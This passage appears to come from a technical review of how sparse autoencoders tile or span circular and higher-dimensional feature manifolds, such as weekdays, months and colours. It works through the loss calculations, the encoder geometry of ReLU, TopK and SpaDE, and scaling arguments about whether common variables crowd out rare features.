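When TopK limits the number of active latents, the benefit of dividing a circle more finely depends on how many latents can be active per circle. If two can be active, three latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, so adding more does not reduce the loss. If only one can be active, the error falls from 0.293 with three latents to 0.006 with 24. The limit applies to the whole activation, so k = 32 allows two active latents per circle if an input involves 16 circular variables, but only one if it involves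 32.

Some SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead of fixing it, so the number can vary from point to point. If each active latent adds 0.02 to the loss, a second latent lowers the loss only where sin² t exceeds 0.02, where t is the angle to the nearest latent's direction. This happens when t is more than 8.1 degrees. With four latents, 18% of the circle is closer than that to a direction and uses one latent. With 24, every point is within 7.5 degrees of a direction and uses one latent, and the average of error plus penalty falls from 0.038 to 0.026. The penalty on the count favours dividing the circle more finely only until every point uses one latent.

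The L1 penalty also discourages a code that uses separate latents for a variable's presence and its value. Suppose a unit-length activation has two perpendicular parts, each of length 0.71. One part is the same for every weekday, and the other is the day's position on the circle. If one latent represents "some weekday" and others represent the position, their strengths must add up to at least 1.41. The sum can be close to 1 if each latent instead points at the whole activation for one day, so that a single latent represents both that a weekday is present and that it is Tuesday.

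### What a count of latents assumes

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, approach the problem by asking which penalty follows from a given account of how activations arise. Like Engels and colleagues, they treat an activation as a sum of a few multidimensional features, here points on manifolds that each lie in a subspace of b dimensions, and they add Gaussian noise of variance σ². A manifold is present with probability p, and its coordinates are then equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of volume V. Under these assumptions, the most probable code for x minimises

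½‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of manifolds present), with λ = σ² ln(V(1 − p)/p)

The penalty comes from the prior. An absent manifold multiplies the probability of the code by 1 − p, and a present one multiplies it by p/V, so switching a manifold on lowers the log probability by ln(V(1 − p)/p). For a variable that appears in 1% of inputs and lies in a disc of radius 1, p = 0.01 and V = π, which gives a penalty of ln(99π), or about 5.7. This penalty is the same for every value of the variable, whether Tuesday or Friday, and whether the point lies on one direction or between two.

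An ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty grows with the number of active latents. Fel and colleagues observe that faithfully reconstructing a manifold that spans b dimensions takes b active latents each time. A code can use fewer by approximating each neighbourhood of the manifold with a single direction. They conclude that, as the sparsity constraint tightens, the best solution covers each manifold with many latents that each respond to only one region, which is called *tiling*.

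Fel and colleagues prove the result about the penalty on manifolds but only remark on the result about tiling. The circle is consistent with the remark, because finer pieces reduce the error only once the budget drops from two active latents to one. The effect is stronger for shapes that bend through more dimensions. The loop of months that winds through four dimensions can need four active latents for an exact reconstruction. With 24 latents and only one active, the error is about 0.014, two and a half times that of the plain circle, but each input uses up to three fewer active latents.

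Fel and colleagues cite earlier findings of tiling as examples of this optimum, including the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each detector responds to curves in its own range of orientations. But some of these detectors are neurons of the classifier itself, and its training didn't limit how many neurons could be active, so a penalty on latents can't fully explain them.

### Tiling without a sparsity penalty

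Neuroscientists already had an explanation for tiling that doesn't involve a penalty. A unit's *receptive field* is the set of inputs on which it is active. Many neurons have small receptive fields. For example, place cells in the rodent hippocampus respond when the animal is in one particular place. Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, proposed that such fields arise in networks where similar inputs must produce similar outputs and no output can be negative.

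*A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) reviews the objective behind these networks. It measures similarity by the scalar product and sets a threshold α. Outputs should stay similar for pairs of inputs above the threshold and be perpendicular for dissimilar pairs. For two outputs h and h′, perpendicular means

h₁h₁′ + h₂h₂′ + … = 0

When no output is negative, no term in this sum is negative, so every term must be zero and two dissimilar inputs can't share any active unit. They could if negative outputs were allowed, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular and use the same two units. On a circle of radius 1 with α = 0, points more than 90 degrees apart count as dissimilar, so in a network that fully met the condition, no unit would be active over an arc wider than 90 degrees. Raising α makes the arcs narrower.

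Sengupta and colleagues prove that the optimal solutions for data on symmetric manifolds have localized receptive fields. A later review, *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), gives their solution for the circle. In the limit of infinitely many units, each receptive field is a truncated cosine, a bump that peaks at one angle and falls to zero on both sides. The review mentions similar results for the sphere and for the set of three-dimensional rotations.

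On a circle of radius 1, an SAE latent with a ReLU also computes a truncated cosine. If its encoder direction points to angle θᵢ and its offset is −c, its activation at angle θ is max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ) − c). SAEs therefore have the same nonnegative outputs and bump-shaped responses as these networks, even without a sparsity penalty.

The result still doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, because their loss has a reconstruction error where these networks have a similarity objective. The proof also requires a symmetric manifold, though *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) reports simulations in which a related network tiled a ring with unevenly sampled points and another ring with its points in four clusters. Fel and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only a single manifold, whereas an activation is thought to be a sum of several.

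Nonnegativity also doesn't determine how fine the tiling is. The four latents of the cosine and sine code are nonnegative too, and each is active over half of the circle. In the exact code with two active latents, each of the n latents has a receptive field 720/n degrees wide, which is 180 degrees for 4 latents, 90 for 8 and 30 for 24. A code that spans the plane and a tiling of the circle therefore differ here only in the width of their receptive fields. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tiling. In shattering, single latents take nearly separate patches, and in *dilution*, groups of overlapping latents share each region.

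### Receptive fields that an encoder can produce

The calculations so far gave each point its best possible strengths. An actual SAE has to compute the strengths with one linear map followed by a fixed nonlinear step. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that this limits the shapes receptive fields can have, and that the limits differ between types of SAE.

Hindupur and colleagues start from the fact that the nonlinear step in an SAE is usually a *projection*. The encoder computes a list of raw scores v, and the SAE replaces v with the nearest point in some set S. Different types of SAE use different sets S. The table shows how this choice affects the scores v = (0.9, 0.4, −0.2). Sparsemax is the nonlinear step in a new SAE that they designed.

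| Step | Set S | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Lists with no negative entry | (0.9, 0.4, 0) |
| TopK, k = 1 | Lists with no negative entry and at most one nonzero entry | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| Sparsemax | Lists with no negative entry that add up to 1 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |

JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a projection onto lists of zeros and ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives (0.9, 0, 0).

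In this account, training an SAE is dictionary learning restricted to codes that the encoder can produce. For each latent to represent one concept, its receptive field has to match the region of activation space that the concept occupies. The choice of SAE type therefore implies an assumption about where concepts lie, even if the designers didn't intend one.

A ReLU latent with encoder direction w and offset c is active wherever w·x + c is positive. This region is a *half-space*, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent is also active on a half-space, because its threshold only moves the boundary. A TopK latent is active where its score is among the k largest. If the scores are plain scalar products, doubling the length of x doubles every score, so their order doesn't change. The receptive field is then a set of wedges, called hyperpyramids by Hindupur and colleagues,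 that widen outwards from a single point. That point is the origin, or the offset b if the encoder subtracts one.

These shapes matter for a circular variable because its strength can vary. Take a ReLU latent that should respond within 15 degrees of its own direction. On a circle of radius 1 this requires a threshold of cos 15°, or 0.966. At radius r the latent is active where

r·cos t > 0.966

A latent whose flat boundary lies 0.966 from the origin is active on a 30-degree arc of a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. At radius 2 the same latent covers 122 degrees, and at any radius below 0.966 it is never active.

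The reconstruction suffers too. With no threshold and an even number of latents, at least four, a ReLU SAE can reconstruct the circle exactly at every radius. But half of the latents are then active on every input, and the L1 sum averages 4/π, or 1.273, whether there are four latents or four thousand. A ReLU encoder can lower the sum only by raising thresholds. With many latents, each active within an angle ψ of its direction at radius 1, and strengths scaled so that the reconstruction at radius 1 is exact, the L1 sum is

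2(sin ψ − ψ cos ψ)/(ψ − sin ψ cos ψ)

The table gives this sum and the length of the reconstruction when the true activation is 10% shorter or longer.

| Angle ψ | L1 sum at radius 1 | Reconstructed length at radius 0.9 | Reconstructed length at radius 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.273 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 45° | 1.063 | 0.57 | 1.47 |
| 30° | 1.028 | 0.14 | 2.17 |
| 15° | 1.007 | 0 | 7.34 |

Narrow arcs have a lower L1 sum but fail badly once the strength varies, because a slightly longer activation switches on more latents and raises the strength of each. JumpReLU is less sensitive, since a latent above its threshold keeps its full score, but with 15-degree arcs it still reconstructs an activation of length 1.1 with a length of 1.98. A fine tiling by a ReLU SAE therefore suits a variable with nearly constant strength, while large variation in strength pushes the SAE towards broad, overlapping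 latents.

A flat boundary does work at every strength if the activation has a component along a direction e, perpendicular to the circle's plane, that grows in proportion to the radius. The activation is then r(e + u), where u is the position on a circle of radius 1. A latent with no offset and encoder direction uᵢ − 0.966e has the score r(cos t − 0.966), where t is the angle between u and uᵢ. This score is positive on the same 30-degree arc for every r. The weekday, month and year shapes that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 are closer to such cones than to flat circles, so a ReLU latent may be able to respond to Tuesday at any strength. But other features in the activation also contribute to the score, and the latent may need a threshold to ignore them.

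TopK needs no such extra direction, because its wedges cover the same angles at every radius. But it keeps only the k highest-scoring latents in the whole dictionary, so when the Tuesday signal is weak, latents unrelated to weekdays can displace the Tuesday latent.

### Clusters at two distances

Hindupur and colleagues tested how well these shapes suit two properties that they think real concepts often have. The first is that some concepts, such as those that differ in magnitude and the circles for weekdays and months, can be separated from others only by a curved boundary. The second is that concepts occupy different numbers of dimensions, from a single direction for truth to a plane for the days of the week. By their analysis, ReLU and JumpReLU can adapt to different numbers of dimensions but need flat boundaries. TopK can handle some curved boundaries if the concepts differ in angle,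 but it uses the same number of latents for every concept.

Their first experiment used six round clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. They trained SAEs with 128 latents and scored each latent against a cluster by F1, which combines the share of the latent's active inputs that belong to the cluster with the share of the cluster's points that activate the latent. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for outer clusters but never exceeded 0.5 for inner ones.

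The geometry explains the gap. The line between two neighbouring outer clusters crosses the inner cluster's direction at distance 3·cos 60°, or 1.5, which is beyond the inner cluster. Any half-space that contains the inner cluster must therefore contain at least one outer cluster, which limits F1 to about two thirds. A half-space that faces straight outwards contains the whole inner cluster and both neighbours, so its precision is one third and its F1 is 0.5, as Hindupur and colleagues observed. TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster. The SAEs ended at similar reconstruction errors, so the loss couldn't be used to tell which of them had latents that matched the clusters.

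The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. They had the same total variance but varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for each cluster, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and kept error within 20% for nearly all clusters. Hindupur and colleagues didn't train a BatchTopK SAE, which can use a different number of latents for each input and might have avoided this failure.

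They then built an SAE for both properties, called SpaDE (sparsemax distance encoder). Each latent has a *prototype* wᵢ, a point in activation space, and its score is the negative squared distance from the activation to that point:

z = sparsemax(−s‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Here s is a learned scale. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the rest add up to 1. An activation may use only one latent if it is close to one prototype, or many if it lies among many prototypes. A latent's receptive field is a flat-sided region around its prototype that can be bounded in every direction. An added penalty, the sum of zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖², pulls active prototypes towards the data. Because the strengths always add up to 1, SpaDE also avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

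SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer clusters. In the second experiment, its number of active latents at one setting nearly matched the dimension of each cluster. Hindupur and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar and tested the SAEs on its activations, using the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower and did best at a different sparsity for each part of speech. The comparison favored the older SAEs, since their results were the best from a search over settings, whereas SpaDE kept a setting from the synthetic data.

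Among SAEs with 200 latents trained on activations of DINOv2, a vision model, for ten classes of photographs, SpaDE had the latents that best matched the classes, with an F1 of 1 for a few classes, including French horns and gas pumps. Some of its latents were still active together across classes, though fewer than in the other SAEs.

None of the four experiments includes a continuous variable with known labels, so they don't show how SpaDE would treat one. Its design suggests that it would divide the variable at least as much as other SAEs do, because each latent is tied to a prototype and covers only the values near it. In the plane with six clusters, SpaDE split one cluster further, and Hindupur and colleagues list overly specialized latents among its risks. They also restricted their study to concepts that exclude one another. Fel and colleagues object that methods of this kind treat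 a sum of two concepts as a single region. If that were strictly true, texts that mention a weekday and a month would need up to 84 regions, compared with 19 separate latents for days and months.

SpaDE shows that the choice of encoder changes which concepts have their own latent. SpaDE still divides a continuous variable into pieces, but the pieces are local at every strength, which a plain ReLU can't achieve on a flat circle.

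### What a group of half-spaces can separate

A latent that covers one part of a circle could still be useful in combination with others. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which concepts ReLU latents can represent, alone or together. They define a concept as a set of activations. A group of latents represents the concept if all of them are active on every activation in the set and, for each activation outside it, at least one is inactive.

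Their conditions use the *convex hull* of a set, the smallest region that contains the set and every straight line between its points. A single latent can separate a concept if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of everything else. A finite group can do so if the concept's hull doesn't contain any other activation. (In both cases, the condition also rules out points that other activations come arbitrarily close to.)

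Seven weekdays on a flat circle, with all other texts at its centre, show what these conditions allow:

- Tuesday at a single strength needs one latent, because each day is a corner of the heptagon.
- "Monday or Wednesday" needs at least two. One latent can cover Monday to Wednesday, and another can leave out Tuesday.
- Tuesday at any strength between 0.5 and 2 also needs at least two. The line from a strong Monday to a strong Wednesday crosses Tuesday's direction at 2·cos 51.4°, or 1.25, so a flat boundary can't keep a weaker Tuesday apart from both. Two boundaries can form a wedge around it.
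- "A weekday is present" can't be separated by any number of latents that must all be active, because the hull of the seven days contains the centre.

The last case changes if the weekdays share a direction of their own, as they do on a cone. The circle of weekday activations is then offset from the activations of other texts, and one latent can separate the whole circle from them. So whether an SAE can have a latent for the presence of a variable depends on how the network arranges the variable's values, as well as on the loss.

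Zhang and colleagues consider only groups of latents that are all active together. In a dictionary with one latent per day, no latent is active on all seven days, so the smallest region in their scheme that contains every weekday is the entire data set. This limit comes from their way of reading latents. The code still contains the information about the weekday, and a person reading the dictionary could instead define "a weekday is present" as any one of the seven day latents being active.

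Overlap between latents adds some resolution. If eight evenly spaced latents each cover 90 degrees of a circle, each pair of neighbours overlaps on an arc of 45 degrees. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of concepts that groups of latents can represent by counting the possible groups. For eight latents taken singly or in pairs, the limit is 8 + 28 = 36. However, only the eight neighbouring pairs overlap on this circle, and Zhang and colleagues note that counting groups doesn't guarantee distinct regions. With TopK, a group can't have more than k members, because its latents must all be active at once.

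These results describe what suitable weights could represent and don't establish that training finds such weights. Zhang and colleagues also show that when a group of m ReLU latents outlines a smooth convex region in r dimensions, the error shrinks at least as fast as m^(−2/(r − 1)). In a plane, this rate is 1/m², which matches how the errors on the circle fell with the number of latents. At this rate, doubling the latents only halves the error in three dimensions and removes about 29% of it in five.

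The same exponents apply to tiling a sphere with one active latent per point. The spacing between n directions on the sphere in r dimensions shrinks as n^(−1/(r − 1)), and the squared error shrinks as the square of the spacing. A hue that lies on a circle can therefore be tiled finely with few latents, while a colour that varies in hue, saturation and brightness needs many more for the same precision.

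## How splitting common variables can crowd out rare features

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so using another one to more finely divide a common variable, such as position on a circle, leaves one fewer for features that don't have one yet. How much this crowds out other features depends on how quickly the gains from finer division shrink.

### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues named the growth of such families of latents *feature splitting*. They compared the latents that respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, in SAEs of increasing size. The SAE with 512 latents had one, which was active on all base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 had three: one responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that decode to readable text. The SAE with 16,384 had many more. Latents from one SAE sometimes merged as well as split in the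 next, so the pattern was not a simple tree.

They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries return coarser versions of it. Splitting would then be harmless, because it would move towards a finite list. But they also suggested that some manifolds have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features, and that this might be why splitting continues. A circle of hues is one example, since no particular number of latents, such as 24 or 48, is the right one for it.

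Larger dictionaries also find new features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added latents from larger GPT-2 SAEs to smaller ones. Adding a latent usually lowered the smaller SAE's error if the latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction already there. Adding a latent above that threshold usually raised the error, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Some of the others combined several latents from the smaller SAE. In the paper's example, six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" give a sparser code.

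### Dividing latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when finer slices would win over new features. They adapted a model that Ari Brill had proposed for how neural networks divide their capacity among the patterns in their data. An activation is again a sum of features, each in its own subspace, and feature i is present in a share pᵢ of inputs. They assume that

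- each latent is active only when one particular feature is present;
- the latent's direction lies in that feature's subspace;
- the subspaces of different features are perpendicular.

The squared error then splits into one term per feature, by Pythagoras' theorem, and the sparsity penalty splits too, because every active latent belongs to one feature. If Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the lowest loss on feature i with nᵢ latents, the average loss is

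p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

and training reduces to choosing the nᵢ, which must add up to the size N of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues accept that real SAEs break these assumptions. Features in superposition are only nearly perpendicular, and an SAE can learn latents for combinations of features.

Suppose first that every feature is simply present or absent. Without a latent, a feature costs 1 whenever it is present. With one latent it costs only the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent adds nothing. The best dictionary gives one latent to each of the N most common features. If frequencies fall with rank as

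pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

then the loss that a larger dictionary could still remove is the sum of the remaining frequencies, which shrinks as N^−α. With α = 0.5, ten times as many latents remove about 68% of it.

### Two regimes

Now let every feature be a manifold whose loss keeps falling as n^−β. One more latent for feature i lowers the total loss by about βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β). At the optimum this gain is equal for all features, since otherwise moving a latent from one to another would help. Solving for nᵢ gives

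nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

Let D be the number of features that get at least one latent. The rarest of them gets exactly one, so nᵢ = (D/i)^γ, and the whole dictionary has

N = D^γ · (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ)

latents. The outcome depends on the sum in brackets.

If β is greater than α, γ is below 1 and the sum grows roughly as D^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). N is then proportional to D, so a dictionary ten times as large finds ten times as many features, and the loss falls as N^−α, as it did for features without inner structure. The number of features found per latent can still be low. D is about N(β − α)/(1 + β), or one feature for every four latents when α = 0.5 and β = 1.

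If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed number however many features there are. N then grows as D^γ, so

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and the loss falls only as N^−β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05 the exponent is 1.05/1.5, or 0.7, and ten times the latents find 10^0.7, or about five times, the features. By the formula for N, a dictionary of one million latents would cover about 7,500 features and one of ten million about 37,500. The most common feature alone would take a third of all the latents. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological.

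A single manifold can crowd out rare features. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues gave only the most common feature a loss that falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it, and made all the others either present or absent, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The same balancing of gains explains this number. The SAE adds latents to the common feature until another one would reduce the loss no more than a latent for a new feature would. This happens when βn^−(1+β) = D^−1.5, where D is the number of features found. For β = 0.05, this puts 97 million latents on one feature and leaves 2.9 million for the rest.

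### Hollow spheres and shells

Whether common variables crowd out rare features depends on the loss curves of trained SAEs, so Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on single artificial manifolds. On a circle of fixed radius, the loss of ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty kept falling through dozens of latents, which matches the calculation for the circle. On hollow spheres in more dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the loss fell with a β of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents.

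That estimate probably exaggerates the danger. The latents' strengths must add up to at least the length of the reconstruction, so for points on a sphere of radius 1, with their penalty of λ = 0.1, no dictionary can get the loss below λ − λ²/4, or 0.0975. The loss curve has to flatten there, so a power law that falls towards zero can't describe it for long. Only the loss above this floor matters for dividing up latents. If it shrinks at the rate at which finer tiling reduces error on a sphere, its exponent in six to eight dimensions is roughly 0.3. With α = 0.5, ten times the latents would then find about seven times the features, which is still in the pathological regime but much milder.

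The results changed when Michaud and colleagues also varied the strength, filling in the space between radius 0.5 and radius 2. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned one latent for each half of each axis, which for a circle gives the four-latent cosine and sine code. JumpReLU SAEs did the same. Feature strength varies in real networks, so Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against the worry that common variables crowd out rare features.

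The argument holds for flat shapes centred on the origin. It is weaker for cones like those in GPT-2, which a ReLU SAE can tile at every strength, and the toy experiments include no cones. Trained SAEs also don't seem to learn a minimal code. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that the variance explained levels off only when the number of latents far exceeds a manifold's ambient dimension. Michaud and colleagues are themselves unsure what happens when a simple loop bends through many dimensions.

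### Looking for crowded directions

If many latents tile one small manifold, their directions should nearly coincide. To test this, Michaud and colleagues computed each latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. At layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model, neighbours were closer than random directions would be, but very few were nearly identical. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a similarity above 0.97. The researchers examined these latents in one SAE and found that every one had a dead neighbour, a latent that was never active in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving latents responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there before the sparsity penalty killed one latent of each pair, but they have no explanation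 they trust.

Results differed in InceptionV1, where a meaningful fraction of the latents in a 7,680-latent SAE had very close neighbours. These latents may tile a variable, or they may be duplicates. An L1 penalty does little to prevent duplicates, because two copies that split one activation between them incur the same penalty as a single latent.

This check detects fine tilings of low-dimensional shapes well. On a circle, 26 evenly spaced latents are enough to push the similarity between neighbours above 0.97. The check is much weaker for the spheres that absorbed the most latents in the toy experiments. By a rough packing estimate, ten thousand latents spread evenly over a sphere in eight dimensions would have a nearest-neighbour similarity of only about 0.85. The Gemma Scope result is therefore evidence against thousands of latents on one circle or curve, but it does not rule out a similar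 number on a shape with more dimensions.

### Estimating α

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate. On logarithmic axes, the curve of frequency against rank had a slope of −0.74 between the 100th and 10,000th latents for an SAE with 16,000 latents, and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They write that this would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

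That step doesn't follow from their own law. If frequency is proportional to i^−(1+α), the slope is −(1 + α), so slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 give an α of −0.43 and −0.26. A negative α is smaller than any β, which puts it in the regime where discovery keeps pace with dictionary size. But a negative α can't describe the whole list of features. The frequencies add up to the average number of features per activation, and with a slope shallower than −1 that total would grow without limit as the list got longer. The curve therefore has to steepen somewhere, and the rare features that a larger dictionary might find are on the steeper part.

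Other measurements give steeper slopes. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted slopes between −1.00 and −1.20 to three TopK SAEs with 16,000 to 65,000 latents, trained on the second layer of the same Gemma model. They also saw a sharp fall among the rarest latents. They replicated their curves on 100,000 tokens, where a latent that is active once in 100,000 would show up only about once, so the shape of that tail is uncertain. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that latent frequencies tend towards Zipf's law, under which frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank, as it is for English words. This corresponds to an α near zero.

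Michaud and colleagues offer another estimate of α, which they call highly speculative. If features are the units that a language model learns one by one as it grows, the rate at which its loss falls with size should reflect α. Published values for that rate are 0.07 and 0.34. The table shows what each estimate implies, with β kept at 0.05, the value from the hollow spheres.

| Basis for α | α | Features found by ten times the latents |
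|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope slopes, as Michaud and colleagues read them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5.0 to 4.1 times |
| The same slopes, read as −(1 + α) | −0.43 to −0.26 | 10 times |
| Slopes from Peter and Søgaard, read as −(1 + α) | 0 to 0.2 | 10 to 7.5 times |
| Loss of language models against size | 0.07 to 0.34 | 9.6 to 6.1 times |

All the estimates from latents share a weakness, because how often a latent is active depends partly on the dictionary. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, found that the latents of wider SAEs are active less often. This is expected when TopK allows 50 active latents at any width, since the frequencies then always add up to 50. Tiling also distorts the curve, because a common feature divided evenly among 1,000 latents appears in the sorted list as a flat stretch of 1,000 rarer latents, with nothing to mark them as one feature.

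### The loss curve and a direct count

The loss is easier to measure. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, it falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how reconstruction error falls with dictionary size in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. With 50 active latents, the exponent dipped in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through the network. The peak was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found at that depth in GPT-4.

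An exponent of 0.18 fits either regime. If α is 0.18 and β is larger, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is 0.18 and α is 0.5, ten times as many latents would yield six times as many features.

Zaher and colleagues found evidence that shape matters. In the larger Gemma model, a measure of the curvature of each layer's activations accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent across layers. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. Among those with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, the number of dimensions alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast error fell, and curvature for 9%. Curvature mainly raised the error that remained at the largest dictionary size. These results make a slow, geometric β more plausible. But in Gemma they measured each layer's activations as a whole, where many features overlap, and didn't measure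 how common the separate features are. Layers with more curved activations may also have a different α.

Counting features would be more direct, and the comparison of GPT-2 SAEs by Leask and colleagues comes closest to doing so. If every latent of the smaller SAE stood for its own feature, the 657 unmatched latents would raise the count from 768 to 1,425 when the dictionary doubled, a factor of 1.86. Discovery in proportion to size would give 2, and α = 0.5 with β = 0.05 would give 1.62. The count may be too high, because the matching threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is an angle of about 46 degrees, so a latent for another part of the same circle can be counted as new. Both dictionaries are also tiny compared with those with millions of latents, where the predictions of the two regimes would differ widely.

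A rare feature can also be missed even when it has a latent. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examined whether latents in TopK SAEs stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. The failures were concentrated among rare features, and the margin between a latent's score and the top-k cutoff predicted them. This can happen even if the dictionary contains no tiled manifold.

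## What trained dictionaries do with years, weekdays and colours

An SAE can tile a circle or use a few latents to span its plane, and theory and toy data don't settle which happens in practice. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined SAEs trained on a language model and found a mixture of the two. They argue that this mixture explains three common complaints about SAEs: dictionaries change between training runs, steering with single latents is unreliable, and automatic labels for latents are poor.

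### Sums of curved shapes

Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation as a sum of points on manifolds, one for each variable present, as *Structuring Sparsity* does. They call this an *additive mixture of manifolds*. For "a Tuesday in March 1987", the sum would include a point on the weekday circle, a point on the loop of months and a point on the curve of years. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the ordinary sparse model. The manifolds are in superposition when their ambient dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the activation. Bhalla and colleagues use this as a working model and don't claim that networks fit it. They call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope.

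An SAE achieves *subspace capture* of a manifold if one fixed group of latents, no larger than the ambient dimension, reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. For the weekday circle, that means two latents. Otherwise the SAE tiles the manifold, using far more latents in total than the ambient dimension. It does this either by shattering, as with one latent per weekday, or by dilution, in which nearby points activate overlapping groups of latents and the active group changes gradually along the manifold.

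Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture occurs. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. Suppose that k directions span the manifold's subspace exactly, the SAE's reconstruction error is small, and

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Then those k latents alone reconstruct the manifold with an error of the same order. The condition on μ is called incoherence. For a circle k is 2, so μ must be below 1/3, and any two directions must be more than 70 degrees apart. No third latent can then lie in the circle's plane with the two that span it. Eight latents spread evenly around the circle break the condition, because neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

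The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealized procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit. Unlike an SAE, this procedure can use negative strengths. Two perpendicular latents with nonnegative strengths can exactly reconstruct only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. An SAE needs at least three latents in the plane to reconstruct the whole circle, and any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. All the compact codes a real SAE could use for such a circle therefore fail the theorem's condition. The four-latent cosine and sine code is also too large to count as capture.

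A second proof supports the objection that SAEs whose latents are points, such as SpaDE, merge concepts that occur together. If every activation is the sum of a weekday and a month, each on a circle of radius 1, and the two circles lie in perpendicular planes, then any prototype close to the data is at a distance of about 1 from the weekday circle. No subset of these prototypes therefore traces the weekday circle. SpaDE also explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama activations, so Bhalla and colleagues concentrate on SAEs whose latents are directions.

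### Forty-eight known shapes

To test these ideas on data with known structure, they used circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each, rescaled all 48 to the same average size, and placed each in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every input was the sum of points from four of the shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million inputs, with k between 3 and 25.

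They measure capture with a *restricted R²*. For each shape, a greedy procedure repeatedly adds the latent whose direction explains the most remaining variance. The score is the share of the shape's variance that the SAE reconstructs using only those latents. If the SAE captures the shape, the score is close to 1 as soon as the number of latents reaches the ambient dimension.

The score peaked near k = 4 and fell on either side. Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes as k grows. At first, latents respond to unrelated shapes and shatter each one. Then compact groups of latents span each shape's subspace. At the largest k, many redundant latents are active at each point.

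A peak at k = 4 is odd, because giving coordinates for four shapes takes about ten active latents (the eight kinds of shape have an average ambient dimension of 2.6). With k = 4 there is only one latent per shape, which should produce tiling according to the calculations for a circle. In a separate analysis of which latents are active together, the groups were cleanest at k between about 8 and 16, closer to the number that coordinates require.

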